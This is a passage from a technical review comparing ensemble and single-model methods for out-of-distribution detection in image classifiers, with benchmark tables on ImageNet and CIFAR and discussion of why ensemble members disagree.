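ZODE's average FPR95 was 8.4 points lower than that of its best member, Swin-B384, but essentially all of that gain came from Textures, where FPR95 fell by 34 points. ZODE improved on Swin-B384 by less than a point on iNaturalist and SUN, and was nearly two points worse on Places.

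Some of the gain on Textures seems to come from the models complementing each other, because ZODE also beat the ResNet-50, the strongest member there, by 11 points. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in about a quarter of the Textures images they inspected. If that share holds for the whole set, ZODE, which accepted only 4.6% of the images as in-distribution, must have flagged many that contain a known class, and the benchmark counts those as successes.

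For four of the five models, Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that minimised FPR95, which requires OOD images. This improved both the individual models and the ensemble, so it doesn't necessarily favour ZODE, but an engineer without OOD data should expect worse results from both.

The other choice was to set α to 6.5%, the higher setting mentioned earlier. If its members were independent, ZODE would accept 93.5% of ID images, but it accepted 94.9%, which is further evidence that these models raise false alarms on the same images.

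### How often every member misses the same image

The any-member rule accepts exactly the OOD images that every member misses, so Xue and colleagues' results for that rule give a more direct test of complementarity. If the members missed images independently, the share of these common misses would be the product of their individual FPR95 values. The table compares the measured share with that product, in percent.

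| Training data | OOD set | Best member misses | All members miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 22.8 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 10.9 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet | SUN | 49.0 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet | Places | 52.3 | 36.7 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 15.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The CIFAR-10 networks rarely all missed the same OOD input. The rate averaged 0.19% over the five OOD sets (the published average of 0.95% is the sum of the five rates). On Places, these shared misses were about as rare as they would be if the networks' misses were independent. This is surprising because the seven convolutional networks were trained on the same images, six of them with the same objective. Xu and colleagues tested three networks trained with cross-entropy from different seeds, using the same kind of score,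 and found a gain of only three points, though they averaged the networks' features. Someone should replicate the CIFAR-10 result before engineers rely on it.

The ImageNet models' misses were far from independent. On SUN, all five models missed the same 29.5% of images, seven times the share expected if their misses were independent, even though their training differed more than that of the CIFAR-10 networks. Many SUN scene photographs contain ImageNet objects, which may explain part of the overlap. This is less of a concern on iNaturalist, a much cleaner set of plant photographs. All five models rarely missed the same image there, but they still did so about a thousand times as often as expected under independence.

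### Adding DINOv2

The 2024 conference version of the paper keeps the same CIFAR-10 figures but adds a sixth ImageNet model, DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. ZODE's average FPR95 improved from 28.1% to 24.1%, but DINOv2 alone reached 27.0%, so the ensemble's lead over its best member shrank from 8.4 points to 2.8.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
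|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone | 3.8 | 29.8 | 38.5 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| ZODE, six members | 2.3 | 41.7 | 49.4 | 3.2 | 24.1 |

If Textures were excluded, DINOv2 would average about 24% and ZODE 31%. DINOv2 alone would be the better choice for an engineer who expects new kinds of scene, but the ensemble would be much better for one who expects close-ups of surfaces.

DINOv2 caught some images that the other five models missed. Xue and colleagues' new results for the any-member rule imply that adding DINOv2 cut the share of images missed by every model from 29.5% to 16.6% on SUN and from 36.7% to 24.0% on Places. DINOv2 therefore caught about 44% of the images that the other five missed on SUN and about 35% on Places. It caught 70% and 62% of all images in the two sets, so the images that the other models missed were harder for DINOv2 too, despite its different objective and data.

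ZODE could not use all of this extra information. When only one of its six members responds to an image, ZODE flags the image only if that member's p-value is about 0.01 or less, while DINOv2 alone can flag anything below 0.05. On SUN and Places, this stricter limit reduced detection more than the other five members improved it.

Results for zero-shot CLIP, another strong single model, are similar. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists its FPR95 as 37.6% on SUN and 44.7% on Places, both lower than the six-member ZODE's. On Textures it was 57.8%, higher than every ZODE member's.

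Results for models with large pre-training sets need careful interpretation, because those sets may contain the supposedly unknown classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that, among those with at least about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, pre-training data had a larger effect on detection. Some of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that included the OOD classes in the test. An ensemble member trained on it may detect an OOD image because it has already learned the image's class, and the same ensemble could do worse on classes that none of its members has seen.

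### COOkeD

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues built COOkeD, a smaller ensemble whose members differ more. It averages, with equal weights, the class probabilities from a classifier trained on the task, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe on CLIP, then computes a detection score from the average. Only the task-trained classifier needs full training, and each image requires one pass through that classifier and one through CLIP.

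The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 classifier, using maximum softmax probability as the detection score. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO dataset to exclude ImageNet objects. For textures and satellite images, the OOD images come from held-out classes of the same dataset.

| Training data | OOD set | Classifier | Probe | Zero-shot CLIP | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO | 77.7 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
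| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 87.1 | 89.1 | 88.5 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.2 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.3 | 93.3 | 82.2 | 93.8 |
| Textures | New textures | 71.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 | 77.7 |
| Satellite images | New land types | 94.9 | 96.3 | 72.5 | 94.3 |

COOkeD helped most on ImageNet, where its members were about equally good. It beat the best member by 4.6 points on NINCO and 3.9 on iNaturalist. In the earlier Gaussian model, gains of that size correspond to about 1.6 independent members out of three. This estimate is rough because COOkeD averages probabilities instead of detection scores.

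On textures and satellite images, zero-shot CLIP was much weaker than the other models, and the ensemble did worse than the probe alone. Class names such as "pitted" or "flecked" may describe a texture too poorly for CLIP to match them with images. CLIP's pre-training was very different from the classifier's, but this difference did not make up for CLIP's weakness when the models were weighted equally.

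COOkeD also provides some evidence for the disagreement explanation. Averaging each member's maximum softmax probability consistently did worse than computing the score from the averaged class probabilities. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain that the averaged scores ignore disagreement about the class. In Xia and Bouganis's seed ensemble, by contrast, averaged entropy and ensemble entropy performed about equally well. Disagreement about the class may be more useful for detection when members differ in pre-training than when they differ in seed. Differences in the scale of the members' confidence could also explain the result.

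### What a second member on the same encoder adds

The probe and zero-shot CLIP share an encoder, so neither can detect differences that the encoder misses. They can still make different errors, because the probe learns from labelled images which features matter for each class, while zero-shot CLIP relies on the class names. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured each member's contribution by leaving members out of the ensemble. The table gives the average AUROC for near and far OOD sets, in percent, now using entropy. In the middle column, corrupted and restyled images of known classes count as ID, so the detector should accept them.

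| Members | ImageNet | ImageNet with covariate shift | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.2 | 64.5 | 81.2 |
| Probe | 80.7 | 62.1 | 88.7 |
| ResNet-18 and zero-shot CLIP | 83.5 | 70.1 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-18, zero-shot CLIP and probe | 84.1 | 68.7 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a transformer | 84.0 | 67.0 | 85.8 |

On ImageNet, adding zero-shot CLIP to the ResNet-18 improved AUROC by 4.3 points, and then adding the probe improved it by only another 0.6. Under covariate shift, the probe made the ensemble worse. On textures, the probe helped a lot but did even better alone, so the gain came from the probe's quality and not from the ensemble's variety.

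The conclusion is the same with a larger CLIP model. On ImageNet, adding the probe to the ensemble then raised AUROC from 85.8% to 87.8%, but the probe alone reached 87.2%. The experiment lacks a control that replaces the probe with a third member that has its own encoder, such as DINOv2.

The last row of the table helps check whether different pre-training data improves detection. Three ordinary classifiers, all trained on ImageNet labels without CLIP, matched COOkeD on ImageNet. COOkeD's advantages were that it took less compute to train and performed better under covariate shift.

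A method from November 2026 makes more deliberate use of two versions of one encoder. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keep a frozen copy of CLIP next to a copy adapted to a few labelled images per class. Let z₀ and t₀ be the frozen image and text features, and zₐ and tₐ the adapted ones, all of length 1. The similarity between an image and a class is

S = (z₀ + zₐ) · (t₀ + tₐ) = z₀·t₀ + z₀·tₐ + zₐ·t₀ + zₐ·tₐ

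The two middle terms compare a frozen feature with an adapted one. If adaptation has taught the model a misleading shortcut, an unfamiliar image may get a high value for zₐ·tₐ, but the terms with frozen features can still keep S low. Tamang and colleagues prove that S ≤ 4 cos(δ/2), where δ is the larger of the angles between the frozen and adapted versions of the image and text features. When δ is 60 degrees, the maximum falls from 4 to 3.46. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that S will separate OOD from ID images. The comparison can catch errors that adaptation introduced, but it can't help when CLIP already placed an unfamiliar image close to a known class and the adapted copy does the same.

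### Three encoders and different kinds of shift

Most of these tests involve new classes. In May 2026, Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested both new classes and corrupted images, using CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. The method, EncMin2L, works as follows:

1. Fit two diffusion models, a type of generative model, to each encoder's features of the ID images. One uses the raw features and the other uses rescaled ones.
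2. For a new image, compute how probable its features are under each model and convert the results to p-values.
3. Take the lower p-value for each encoder and recalibrate it on ID data, because the lower of two p-values is small too often.
4. Flag the image if the lowest of the three recalibrated values falls below a threshold set on ID data.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The single-encoder rows show the better-performing diffusion model for CLIP and for the ResNet-50, and the raw-feature model for DINOv2. The last row uses k-nearest-neighbour distance instead of a diffusion model.

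| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| EncMin2L | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

Each encoder was best at one kind of shift and clearly worse at another. The ensemble was slightly behind the best encoder in every column, but it was the only detector to stay above 0.94 in all three. Its benefit was therefore consistent detection when the kind of shift was not known in advance.

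Removing one encoder at a time confirms this. AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.829 on house numbers without CLIP, from 0.943 to 0.830 on CIFAR-100 without DINOv2, and from 0.961 to 0.834 on corrupted images without the ResNet-50. On the shifts where the removed encoder was weak, the remaining pair usually did slightly better than all three.

Bhuyan also proves that testing the lowest p-value detects at least as many OOD images as testing any single encoder's p-value at the same threshold. As with the any-member rule, this guarantee no longer holds when every detector must accept the same share of ID images, so the ensemble can detect fewer OOD images than its best member.

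The encoders' scores on ID images had rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.39, while the correlation for the two diffusion models built on one encoder was about 0.92. By the formula for the effective number of members, two models on one encoder are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones, and three encoders with a typical correlation of 0.28 are equivalent to about 1.9. Correlation on ID images doesn't show whether members miss the same OOD images, but the results with one encoder removed show that these encoders often miss different ones.

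Part of this complementarity comes from the scoring methods rather than the encoders. DINOv2 seems almost unable to detect corruption when a diffusion model scores its features (AUROC 0.569), but nearest-neighbour distance on the same features reaches 0.867. The same change in scoring raises the ResNet-50's AUROC on house numbers from 0.762 to 0.970. An ensemble of nearest-neighbour detectors on all three encoders would show how much of the benefit remains with a better score, but Bhuyan does not report one.

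With CIFAR-100 as the training data, DINOv2 with nearest neighbours beat the ensemble on both of the harder OOD sets, scoring 0.930 against 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and 0.881 against 0.806 on house numbers. That experiment did not test corrupted images, the shift on which DINOv2 had been weakest.

An engineer can look for such weaknesses without OOD data. Bhuyan blurred ID images, added noise, and measured how far each model's average log-likelihood fell. It fell by 4,171 for the ResNet-50 with rescaled features and by 81 for DINOv2. The size of the fall correctly predicted how all six diffusion models ranked on corrupted CIFAR-10. The benchmark's corruptions include similar blur and noise, so this is a favourable test, and Bhuyan warns that the ranking may not hold for shifts such as weather effects.

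## Whether a single model can give the same result

An ensemble's advantage might come from its size alone, in which case an engineer could train one larger network and skip the independent training.

### Matching an ensemble with a larger network

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a seed ensemble has any advantage over a single network that performs equally well. It compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network of the same depth. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was 94.26% accurate and the wide network 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, the figures were 86.10% and 86.26%.

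The comparison matched the single network to the ensemble on accuracy, not parameter count. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights, so the single network was probably several times larger than the whole ensemble. The comparison can show whether ensembles have a property that an equally accurate single network lacks, but not which option uses fewer computing resources.

To measure diversity, they used a quadratic version of entropy, U(p) = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², which splits in the same way:

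U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + V

V is the variance of each class's probability across the members, summed over the classes. If two members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), their average uncertainty is 0.02, V is 0.48, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50. Repeating the analysis with mutual information gave similar results.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images all belonged to known classes. They came from newly collected test sets or a different source of photographs, or were artificially corrupted. V was higher on shifted images overall, but when they compared only images with the same average uncertainty, V was nearly the same for in-distribution and shifted images. The exceptions, such as one network under strong artificial noise, followed no consistent pattern.

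If V has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs at every level of average uncertainty Ū, a detector gains nothing from it:

P(V, Ū | OOD) / P(V, Ū | ID) = P(Ū | OOD) / P(Ū | ID)

The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio on the left, which no longer contains V. Xia and Bouganis found nearly the same pattern for new classes on two of the three sets they checked, so the pattern is not limited to covariate shift.

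However, Ū is an average over five networks, and a single network supplies only one of the five values. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, this averaging alone lowered FPR95 by more than four points. The result is therefore strong evidence against disagreement as a separate signal, but it does not count against the complementary-error explanation.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly V. In a second experiment, which addresses size more directly, Abe and colleagues measured how much ensembling improved the Brier score on each image and how much switching to the wide network improved it. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

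Some correlation is inevitable because both methods are improving on the same ResNet-18, and both have more room to improve on images that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong. Abe and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of single networks and pairs of ensembles. The improvements from the ensemble and the wide network were about as similar to each other as the improvements within these pairs.

They also found that an ensemble was as accurate on shifted images as would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. But staying accurate under a shift is different from detecting it, and none of these tests included new classes. When Fang and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar total size at detecting new classes, the ensemble did better on ImageNet and the single network did better on CIFAR-10.

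### Why widening a model can replace averaging

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain the similarity with a simplified model, the random-feature regressor. It predicts a number from D random features:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

The argument has four steps:

1. Draw the parameters ω₁, ..., ω_D at random and keep them fixed. Each one defines a feature, such as max(0, ωᵢ·x). This is like a neural network whose first layer never trains.
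2. Fit only the weights θᵢ to N training examples. If D is larger than N, the model is overparameterised, and many choices of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the choice with the smallest sum of squares.
3. Increase D. The sums over random features approach fixed averages, so the prediction approaches a fixed function, h∞, which no longer depends on the random draw.
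4. Alternatively, keep D fixed, train many such models on the same data with different random features, and average their predictions. This average also approaches h∞.

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, the features are ωˣ, and ω is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The prediction at x = 2 is then Σωᵢ³ / Σωᵢ². For an infinitely wide model, this is the average of ω³ divided by the average of ω², or 4.5 / 2.5 = 1.8.

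A model with two features predicts 1 if it draws two ones, 1.8 if it draws a one and a two, and 2 if it draws two twos. The average over infinitely many such models is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1.8 + ¼ × 2 = 1.65. With ten features per model, the average is 1.78.

The ensemble is close to the wide model but not equal to it, although Dern and colleagues state that the two are exactly equal under conditions this example meets. In their proof, they split a feature's value at the new input into a linear prediction from its values at the training inputs, and a remainder. The prediction gives h∞. The remainder is uncorrelated with the training values, and they treat its contribution as averaging to zero. This is correct for Gaussian features, where uncorrelated parts are also independent, but not in general.

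In practice, the gap is small when each member has many features. Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 models with ramp-shaped features like those in step 1 and saw no difference between the average and the infinitely wide model.

The same reasoning applies approximately when the total number of parameters is limited. Averaging M independent models divides the variance of the prediction by M, and giving one model M times as many features divides it by roughly M. Dern and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict house prices and found that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had nearly the same error.

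Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) prove in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that one large model has a lower expected error than any ensemble with the same total number of features. The proof assumes that the features behave like Gaussian ones and that the regularisation (the penalty on large weights) is the best possible. The difference is small if every ensemble member is overparameterised. In their experiments, ensembles stayed close to the best error over a wider range of penalties, so they may be safer when an engineer cannot tune the penalty well.

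### What disagreement measures in this theory

If the members' average prediction is h∞, the variance of their predictions at x is

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

This quantity is the expected squared change in an ensemble member's prediction if the member were widened without limit. It measures how much the prediction depends on the member's limited width, which need not match how unfamiliar the input is.

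With Gaussian features, the two do match. The variance is then

Var[h(x)] = r²(x) × ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where ‖h∞‖ measures the size of the function h∞ and does not depend on x. The term r²(x) is the part of the features at x that the training inputs cannot predict. It is zero at the training inputs and generally grows as x becomes less like them. It is also the uncertainty that a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model, would assign to x.

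With other features, the rest of the formula can depend on x too. Dern and colleagues plotted both quantities for ramp-shaped features and found the two differed substantially across the input range. They conclude that ensemble variance is not a reliable measure of uncertainty in any conventional sense.

Disagreement may still work as a detection score, because a quantity that is wrong as a Bayesian uncertainty can still rank unfamiliar inputs highly. The theory also concerns numerical predictions, not the detection of new classes. One wide model can reproduce the ensemble's average prediction, but it provides no second prediction to compare with the first, so disagreement can't be measured.

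### Large networks as implicit ensembles

The Gaussian formula divides by D, so wider members disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes that this happens because a large network already averages many different internal components, so an ensemble of large networks is like an ensemble of ensembles.

A small calculation shows why this would reduce disagreement. Suppose that on one unfamiliar input, each small network gives a class a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, and there are only two classes. Now let each member be the average of several such networks. With a very large number of members, the values in nats are:

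| Networks averaged in each member | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information between members | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.509 | 0.184 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.606 | 0.087 | 0.693 |
| 16 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |

Each time the number of networks per member doubles, mutual information falls by about half. The ensemble entropy stays the same because the underlying networks have not changed. Disagreement between networks in the same member now counts as that member's own uncertainty.

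This strengthens the size objection. A single member built from 16 networks has an entropy close to the maximum of 0.693, so it would usually flag this input on its own. If a large network works the same way, its ordinary entropy already contains much of the information that disagreement in a seed ensemble would provide.

Kirsch first tested explicit ensembles of ensembles. He trained 24 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, then grouped them into 12 pairs, eight triples and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers fell towards zero, and its AUROC slowly declined.

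He then trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. The OOD images showed clothing and came from Fashion-MNIST. The table compares the narrowest networks with networks 128 times as wide.

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
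| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement fell by half on clothing and by three quarters on digits, so the ratio of clothing to digit disagreement rose from about 6 to 11, and detection improved slightly. Lower disagreement therefore does not necessarily make detection worse, though it may on harder tasks. Kirsch cites an experiment in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 became clearly worse at detection as they grew wider.

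If large networks contain hidden ensembles, it should be possible to extract them. Kirsch took one wide digit classifier and searched for ten sets of its weights that differed as much as possible while each still classified the training digits well. The ten sub-models disagreed nearly as much as separately trained networks of the original width, but their combined entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the intact network.

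For large image classifiers, he removed the last averaging step, which pools predictions from different parts of the image, and treated each part's prediction as an ensemble member. On new photographs of known classes, disagreement between these predictions sometimes identified likely misclassifications better than the original network's entropy did, but the results varied with the network and the measure.

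These experiments are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it. Training can find sub-models that disagree even if the network did not previously work by averaging them. Kirsch also acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain why wider networks disagree less.

### Members with different data or objectives

The theory assumes that all members draw their features from one distribution and train on the same data. This describes a seed ensemble, but not an ensemble of CLIP, DINOv2 and an ImageNet classifier. Ruben and colleagues list the assumption of identical data and tasks as an important limitation of their analysis.

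We can call the earlier example's model, with features ωˣ, model A and compare it with a model B whose features are ω for every input. After training on the same example, B predicts 1 everywhere. Widening A brings its prediction at x = 2 closer to 1.8, while B's stays at 1. The two models therefore continue to disagree however wide they are, and widening A doesn't make it behave like their average, which is 1.4.

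One wide model with equal numbers of both kinds of feature would also predict 1.4, so the example does not prove that an engineer needs two models. It shows a need for different features. Separate training is one way to get them, but a single network might also learn both kinds if its training rewarded both.

Abe and colleagues sorted 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 78 ImageNet classifiers into groups of similar accuracy, then built ensembles of four from each group, mixing architectures and training methods. These ensembles were no more accurate under shift than single networks with the same accuracy on unshifted data. This result counts against the reply as it applies to variety in architecture, but the test measured accuracy rather than shift detection, and the members were all classifiers for the same task.

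Xu and colleagues did test detection, but they compared three training objectives with a large network that had no supervised contrastive training. Their small network trained to imitate the ensemble is better evidence for the objection that a single model can give the same result, because it kept most of the ensemble's benefit.

The tests of ZODE and COOkeD included members with different pre-training data, but they did not compare the ensemble with a single network of the same total size trained on all the members' data and objectives. The claim that one model can do as well is most plausible for such a network, and these tests leave that case open. Training one would be expensive, and an engineer who downloads existing models has a practical reason to combine them even if a single network could in principle do as well.

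### Complementary signals across layers

A single network also has more than one place to look for a shift. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compute a detection score at several layers of CLIP instead of only the last. Their method needs no further training:

1. Take the image features at each layer and pass them through CLIP's final projection, which makes them comparable with the text features of the class names.
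2. At each layer, compute the maximum softmax probability over the classes.
3. Form combinations of up to five layers, always including the last, and average their scores.
4. Choose the combination whose scores on unlabelled ID images are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram.

The last step uses no OOD data. It assumes that tightly grouped ID scores are easier to separate from OOD scores. This is plausible, but the OOD scores could fall in the same narrow range.

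With ImageNet as the ID data, the method lowered the average FPR95 of one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, from 42.3% to 30.7%. It also lowered FPR95 on the near-OOD images in NINCO from 79.7% to 66.7%. The method added only about 3% to the computing time because a single pass through the network produces the outputs of all the layers.

Individually, most intermediate layers were worse detectors than the last layer, so the gain comes from combining them. This resembles an ensemble whose members make complementary errors, and Magesh and colleagues' earlier results with layers of one CIFAR-10 network also suggest this.

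The benefit depends heavily on the network. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, improved only from 37.16% to 37.09%, and transformers trained on class labels hardly improved. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that features change more from layer to layer in CLIP than in these transformers, while predictions in the smaller CLIP models stay fairly consistent. In the transformers trained on class labels, early layers gave nearly uniform predictions, which add little to an average.

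### Complementary signals across scoring methods

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) instead combines several scoring methods on one network. The method multiplies measures based on the logits, the features and the distance to the nearest class average. Before computing some of these measures, it rescales or limits unusual feature values, which tends to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

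One component checks whether the network's classifier predicts the same class as the nearest class average in feature space. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the two predictions agreed on 90% of ID images but on only 43% to 66% of images in the four OOD sets. A single network can therefore also provide a disagreement signal, by comparing two predictions made from the same features.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for both approaches, with ImageNet as the ID data. BiT is a large convolutional network. The "best other method" is the one with the lowest average in Rakotoarivony's comparison.

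| Network and method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, last layer | 30.7 | 37.4 | 43.7 | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| CLIP, several layers | 16.0 | 45.6 | 35.7 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| BiT, best other method | 36.9 | 34.7 | 49.2 | 12.0 | 33.2 |
| BiT, combined methods | 26.9 | 30.6 | 45.0 | 7.7 | 27.6 |
| Transformer, best other method | 1.9 | 34.5 | 43.0 | 29.2 | 27.1 |
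| Transformer, combined methods | 2.2 | 35.9 | 46.7 | 19.8 | 26.1 |

Combining methods improved BiT's results on every set. It improved the transformer's average by one point, but only because of Textures, and results on the other three sets got slightly worse. Combining CLIP's layers worsened results on SUN by eight points, and more than two thirds of CLIP's total improvement came from Textures.

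Rakotoarivony gives a proof that multiplying scores separates ID from OOD inputs at least as well as the best single score. The proof assumes that the scores vary together more on ID inputs than on OOD inputs, and it defines separation as the difference between the average ID score and the average OOD score. That difference is a poor measure of detection, because multiplying any score by ten makes the difference ten times as large but leaves FPR95 and AUROC unchanged. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the proof.

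On the same four OOD collections, both networks with combined methods did better than ZODE with five models (28.1%) and worse than ZODE with six (24.1%). This comparison is rough because the networks differ in their training. The five-model ZODE's lead came from Textures, but a single BiT network matched ZODE's 4.6% there with one existing score, ViM, which combines energy with the part of the features outside their main directions of variation.

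An engineer should therefore try several layers and scoring methods on one network before adding more. A fair test of an ensemble would try these options on its best member, and on the other members too, since they can be combined with ensembling.

Combining a model's layers may recover a detail that an early layer retains and the last layer discards, but all the layers come from one training run, and the detector must still score that detail as unusual. One could test whether earlier layers of ZODE's first five models, or other scores on their features, catch the SUN images that only DINOv2 caught. This would show how much of DINOv2's contribution required another model.

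## Ensembles built on one pre-trained model

Pre-training several models takes a lot of compute, so engineers often build an ensemble from one pre-trained model. They train several small heads on the features of a frozen encoder, or they fine-tune several copies of the whole network. The members can still differ, but only in limited ways. The limit is clearest with a frozen encoder, because every head receives the same features.

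### Heads on a frozen encoder

Let φ(x) be the encoder's features for input x, and let gₘ be the head of member m, so that the member's output is gₘ(φ(x)). If an unfamiliar input x′ has the same features as a familiar input x, then gₘ(φ(x′)) = gₘ(φ(x)) for every member. Averages, votes and disagreement scores are therefore the same for both inputs, regardless of how many heads there are or how they are trained.

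A small linear example shows what the heads can still detect. Each input is three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The encoder discards x₃, so the features are (x₁, x₂). In the training data, x₁ varies between −1 and 1, x₂ and x₃ are always zero, and the correct output equals x₁.

Head m computes aₘx₁ + bₘx₂ from random starting values of aₘ and bₘ. Each step of gradient descent changes bₘ in proportion to x₂. Because x₂ is always zero in training, bₘ never moves from its random start, while aₘ converges to 1 in every head. Suppose that three heads start with bₘ equal to 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. After training, their outputs are:

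| Input | Features | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), familiar | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, 2, 0), change in an unused direction | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0, 2), change in a discarded direction | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (10, 0, 0), extreme value in a used direction | (10, 0) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The heads disagree about (1, 2, 0) because training did not determine their response to x₂. They must agree about (1, 0, 2) because it has the same features as the familiar input. They also agree about (10, 0, 0), although it lies far outside the training data, because training gave every head the same response to x₁.

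The variance of the heads' outputs is x₂² times the variance of the bₘ, so disagreement ranks inputs by the size of x₂. A single distance score on the features would detect the same change, and it would also flag (10, 0, 0). In this example, the ensemble of heads indirectly measures something that one model's features already show.

Even this disagreement depends on how the engineer trains the heads. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would pull every bₘ to zero and make the heads agree. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, which score text by predicting how much people will prefer it. Its ensembles of heads are instead trained with a penalty on the distance between each head's weights and their random starting values. In the linear example, this penalty would leave each bₘ at its starting value.

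Two real images rarely have exactly equal features, but nearly equal features give nearly equal outputs from every head if small changes in a head's input cause only small changes in its output. A head could amplify a tiny difference, but it would usually also amplify the ordinary variation among familiar images.

### Collapsed heads and collapsed features

Heads on one encoder can be too similar even when the features contain useful differences. The training loss of a linear head is convex, so heads that start from different weights tend towards the same predictions, whereas whole networks end up in separate basins. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) distinguish this collapse of the heads, which better training can repair, from feature collapse, in which the encoder gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. They state that making the heads more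 varied cannot undo feature collapse.

They tried two fixes, using 32 heads on a frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. One penalised heads for having similar weights. The other gave each head its own small layer and penalised correlations between the values in those layers. The table gives AUROC in percent, with mutual information as the score for the ensembles.

| Detector | Near OOD | Far OOD |
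|---|---|---|
| 32 heads, different random starts | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| 32 heads, penalty on similar weights | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| 32 heads, penalty on correlated values | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| One network, maximum softmax probability | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| One network, k-nearest-neighbour distance | 88.7 | 93.4 |

Both repairs worked, but the best ensemble of heads only matched the simplest score from the original network. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same features did better than either of these, as the linear example suggests.

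On a weaker convolutional network with ten heads, the penalty on correlated values lowered AUROC on near-OOD images from 0.644 to 0.591, even though it increased the variance between the heads' predictions. On familiar images, that variance was about 170 times as high as with the penalty on weights, and roughly 40% of the variance between ten separately trained networks. A penalty can make heads' predictions differ without making them differ more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

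### Fine-tuning several copies

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so an encoder could recover a detail that it discarded during pre-training, depending on the new data. In the linear example, suppose the encoder's features are Wx, where the column of the matrix W for x₃ is zero. The gradient for that column is proportional to x₃. If x₃ is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, the column stays at zero in every copy, even though it is trainable. If x₃ varies and helps to predict the labels, the copies can learn to use it.

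In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested an ensemble of this kind. They copied one language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all its weights on people's choices between two summaries. Each copy was trained on its own random half of these comparisons. Their main model had 417 million parameters, and they repeated some tests with a smaller and a larger one.

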